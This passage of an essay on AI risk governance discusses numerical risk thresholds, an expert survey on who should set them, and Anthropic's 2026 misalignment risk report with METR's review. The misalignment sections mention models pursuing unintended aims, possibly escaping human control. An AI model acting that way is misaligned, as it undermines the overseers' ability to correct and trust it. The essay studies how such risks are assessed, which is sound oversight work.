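Suppose a developer claims that the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack through its model is at most 1%, and assessors are 95% confident in the claim. If they know nothing about the chance of an attack when the claim is false, it could be as high as 1, so the upper bound on the overall chance is 0.0095 + 0.05, or about 6%. Tightening the claim to 0.1% at the same confidence only lowers the bound to about 5.1%. Keeping the 1% claim but raising confidence to 99% lowers it to about 2%. If confidence stays at 95%, a good argument that the chance of an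 attack is no more than 10% even if the 1% claim is false lowers the bound to about 1.5%.

A report should state the harm, the limit Z, the period and the conditions of use that make up the claim. It should give the confidence in that claim as a number, and say who supplied the number, what evidence they used, and how bad things could be if the claim is wrong. It also needs a separate figure for whether Z is acceptable, because a reader can fully believe that the yearly chance of an attack is at most 1% and still find 1% intolerable.

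In some industries, a developer can skip much of this by following a standard that specifies the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues mention such standards for cars and aircraft software, but the most advanced AI has no equivalent.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold fixes Z in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm and gives examples from other industries. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once per billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

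The upper and lower nuclear figures differ by a factor of a hundred. Between them, operators must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means until further measures would cost "grossly" more than they are worth. Critics have called that principle vague. A panel's graded judgements would be most useful in this middle range, where even an industry with numerical limits relies on a vague criterion.

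Company policies mostly set thresholds for capability rather than risk. Capability is easier to test, but it is an imperfect proxy because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. A developer that considers only whether an ability could cause a disaster, and not how likely that is, may set the threshold too low and restrict models needlessly. Training compute is an even cruder proxy, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to select models for closer inspection.

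They recommend that companies first define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They don't want a risk estimate alone to decide a release until such estimates become more reliable.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, would let the numbers bind more tightly. Their method has three steps:

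1. Someone sets a risk tolerance, such as a yearly chance of at most 10% that a language model helps somebody damage critical infrastructure.
2. The developer turns this into pairs of measurable limits. If the model reaches a certain score on a risk indicator, such as a set of hacking tasks, its safeguards must reach a matching score on a control indicator, such as the success rate of containment measures.
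3. If the safeguards can't reach that score, development stops until they can.

A company that knows any two of the tolerance, the risk score and the control score can calculate the third. For example, a company with a fixed tolerance and weak safeguards can work out how capable a model it may build.

Both proposals depend on experts to translate a risk into a capability, and the Cybench pilot shows that the same risk limit can give very different capability thresholds depending on which experts a company invites. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking task a model would have to solve to raise a criminal group's chance of installing malware at a large company by 10 percentage points. The pilot's baseline was 25%, so that increase would bring the chance to 35%. Group A's estimates pass 35% at the puzzle that took the fastest humans 42 minutes, while Group B's don't pass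 it until the hardest puzzle, which took 330 minutes.

The tolerance in the first step is also somewhat vague, since a brief outage at one power station may or may not count as damage to critical infrastructure. An evaluator could ask a panel about such cases in advance.

Companies can also set tiers before they train a model, as the EU Code requires for most systemic risks. Koessler and colleagues see this as a defence against motivated reasoning, because companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable once they know how large it is. The defence works only if the tiers don't change afterwards. Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, so he reads it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Between its previous risk report and August 2026, the company updated its threshold for automated AI research. A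 revision may be an improvement, but readers need the old wording, the new wording and the date of the change to judge whether a result prompted it.

### Who should set the limit

Experts largely agree that companies shouldn't set such limits alone. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked specialists how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. Most of those invited were members of an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the rest were other AI researchers.

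| Who should set thresholds | Average answer |
| --- | --- |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders, including affected people | +1.08 |

Respondents worried that conflicts of interest would influence the process (+1.54) and that companies would play down risks to stay under a limit (+1.44). They wanted outsiders to be able to verify whether a system had crossed a threshold (+1.56). They supported involving the public (+0.66) less strongly than involving academics (+1.43), partly because some doubted that the public knew enough to contribute. That doubt is a better reason to exclude the public from estimating failure rates than from deciding which rates to tolerate.

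Respondents agreed much less on how to use the thresholds. They thought that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (+1.22), but their average score for treating them as a strict rule was 0.00. Many were probably lukewarm about a strict rule rather than strongly for or against it, since this statement wasn't among the five with the widest spread of answers. They disagreed most about whether to define any thresholds by training compute.

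Respondents from companies were slightly against deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others favoured it (+0.70). Company respondents were also less supportive of notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (+0.50 against +1.33).

The sample wasn't random, and nearly a third of respondents lived in the United States. The survey had no direct question about whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made them look more popular than they are. Still, the strong opposition to companies acting alone matters for P(A | x). If a company reports that 60% of its own safety staff accept a rate, that figure comes from a group that most of these experts wouldn't trust to set the threshold.

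### Anthropic's "low" misalignment risk

Two public judgements from late 2026 show what graded answers might have changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk that its models pursue aims their developers didn't intend (misalignment) and do serious damage in high-stakes work. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low", but noted that the evidence could still support "very low", so the case was borderline between two vague terms.

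The argument behind the rating also uses words instead of numbers. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence, two of which make such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If the four lines of evidence fail independently, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.5%. If they fail together, it could be as high as 20%. Calling 0.5% "very unlikely" is reasonable, but 20% is only "unlikely", and the labels don't show how much Anthropic thinks the four lines of evidence overlap.

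The independent evaluator METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, its reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". These verdicts are compatible because someone can think the risk is probably low without thinking the report justifies confidence that it is. METR (2026) had drawn a similar distinction in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low".

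Reviewers whose "best guess" is that the risk is low could mean a probability of 0.55 or 0.95. Under the break-even rule, a probability of 0.55 would justify continuing only if the loss from being wrong were less than 1.2 times the gain from being right. At 0.95, the loss could be up to 19 times the gain. The size of the probability matters far more to the decision than whether the reviewers agreed.

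Conditional probabilities would have been even more useful. METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because of the models' limited abilities, and less because of their safeguards or training. To use invented figures, the reviewers might have put the probability that "low" was correct at 0.9 for July's models, but at only 0.5 for a model that could work unsupervised for a month. Readers would then have known that the reassurance might not apply to the next model.

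A probability from Jurkovic and colleagues would have had the same limits as their review, and it couldn't have determined how much risk counts as "low". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing.

### A threshold met on expectation

The second judgement concerns a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is met if AI is speeding up the company's progress enough, or if the company expects it to. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

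The filing came five days after two reports from METR, which had seen the company's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that abilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and thought a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

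"Dramatic" is vague, and a panel could grade it the same way it grades "acceptable". Suppose the probability that the word applies is 0.2 at a speed-up of 1.3 times, 0.6 at 2 times and 0.95 at 3 times, and that these speed-ups have probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.24, so the overall probability that the speed-up is "dramatic" is about 0.59.

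The break-even rule is reversed for a warning. If a false alarm does harm C and a missed warning does harm M, the company should declare the threshold met when the probability exceeds C / (C + M). If M is nine times C, the break-even probability is 0.1. METR's "plausible" might then have been enough for a declaration in July, and 0.59 would be well above what is needed. An evaluator who required 0.9 for a warning, as for a release, would be guarding against false alarms when missed warnings do more harm.

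Stating probabilities would also have separated what Anthropic had observed in its current models from what it expected of later ones. For example, it could have put the chance that current models met the threshold at 0.4, and the chance that its models would meet it by June 2027 at 0.85. The date makes the second estimate much easier to prove wrong, because a panel could later judge whether the models had met the threshold and outsiders could score the forecast.

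Outsiders still couldn't have reproduced either number. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. A probability also wouldn't have determined what the company should do after declaring the threshold met.

### False precision, motivated numbers and blame

The decision is often the same even if the probability is less exact than it looks, which is the usual complaint about such figures. With a bar of 0.9, the company holds the assistant back whether its probability is 0.69 or 0.75. The ratio of L to G is usually much less certain than the probability. If L could be anywhere from 5 to 20 times G, the bar lies between 0.83 and 0.95, so the rule doesn't decide the case for a system at 0.9. Reporting the ratio at which the decision would flip, 2.2 for the assistant, avoids the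 false precision of picking one value for L.

A more serious problem is that, as Koessler and colleagues warn, risk thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. A company can easily bias a panel's judgment in the same way. If it leaves out the three strictest of the 20 assessors, the share accepting the assistant rises from 0.90 to 1 at a rate of 0.1%, from 0.60 to 0.71 at 0.5% and from 0.30 to 0.35 at 1%. The overall probability rises from 0.69 to 0.78, even though the system and the tests haven't changed. An executive who wants to deploy can also argue for a smaller L.

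Replacing the probability with a word like "low" doesn't remove the incentive, because a company can stretch the word's meaning as easily as it can adjust a number, and readers are less likely to notice. It helps more if the company settles the list of assessors, their answers for each rate, the ratio of L to G and the threshold before testing starts, and files a dated copy with a regulator. The company could still change any of these afterwards, but it would have to do so openly.

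Relying on numbers can also make it unclear who is responsible for a decision. If 20 assessors supply one set of figures, testers supply another and a formula combines them, an executive can say that the method made the decision. Campos and colleagues would make one named person responsible for managing each risk, with the board overseeing senior managers and an independent auditor free to challenge them. That person could sign off on the threshold as well as the release, and give written reasons for any deployment that falls below it. A committee that declares a risk "acceptable" without giving figures can also hide who decided, and it leaves less for anyone to question later.

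One argument for using numbers is that they make disagreement visible. A panel that publishes its split vote shows the public a disagreement that a unanimous press release would conceal. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and she argues that safety standards can't develop from opaque judgement. A probability attached to a dated event would be such a claim. But it wouldn't solve the scientific problem she also identifies, that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control.

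Outsiders can also check a record of past probabilities, though slowly. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, or four to eight in two years. Suppose each report contains one claim that the company calls 95% certain, but such claims are true only 80% of the time. With eight reports, there is a 17% chance that every claim turns out to be true. A reader would need many more claims, or smaller ones that can be checked sooner, to expose the overconfidence.

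Secrecy slows the checking further. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy. The company could put probabilities in that report without revealing what is driving the speed-up, but readers would have to take most of them on trust until the forecast dates arrive.
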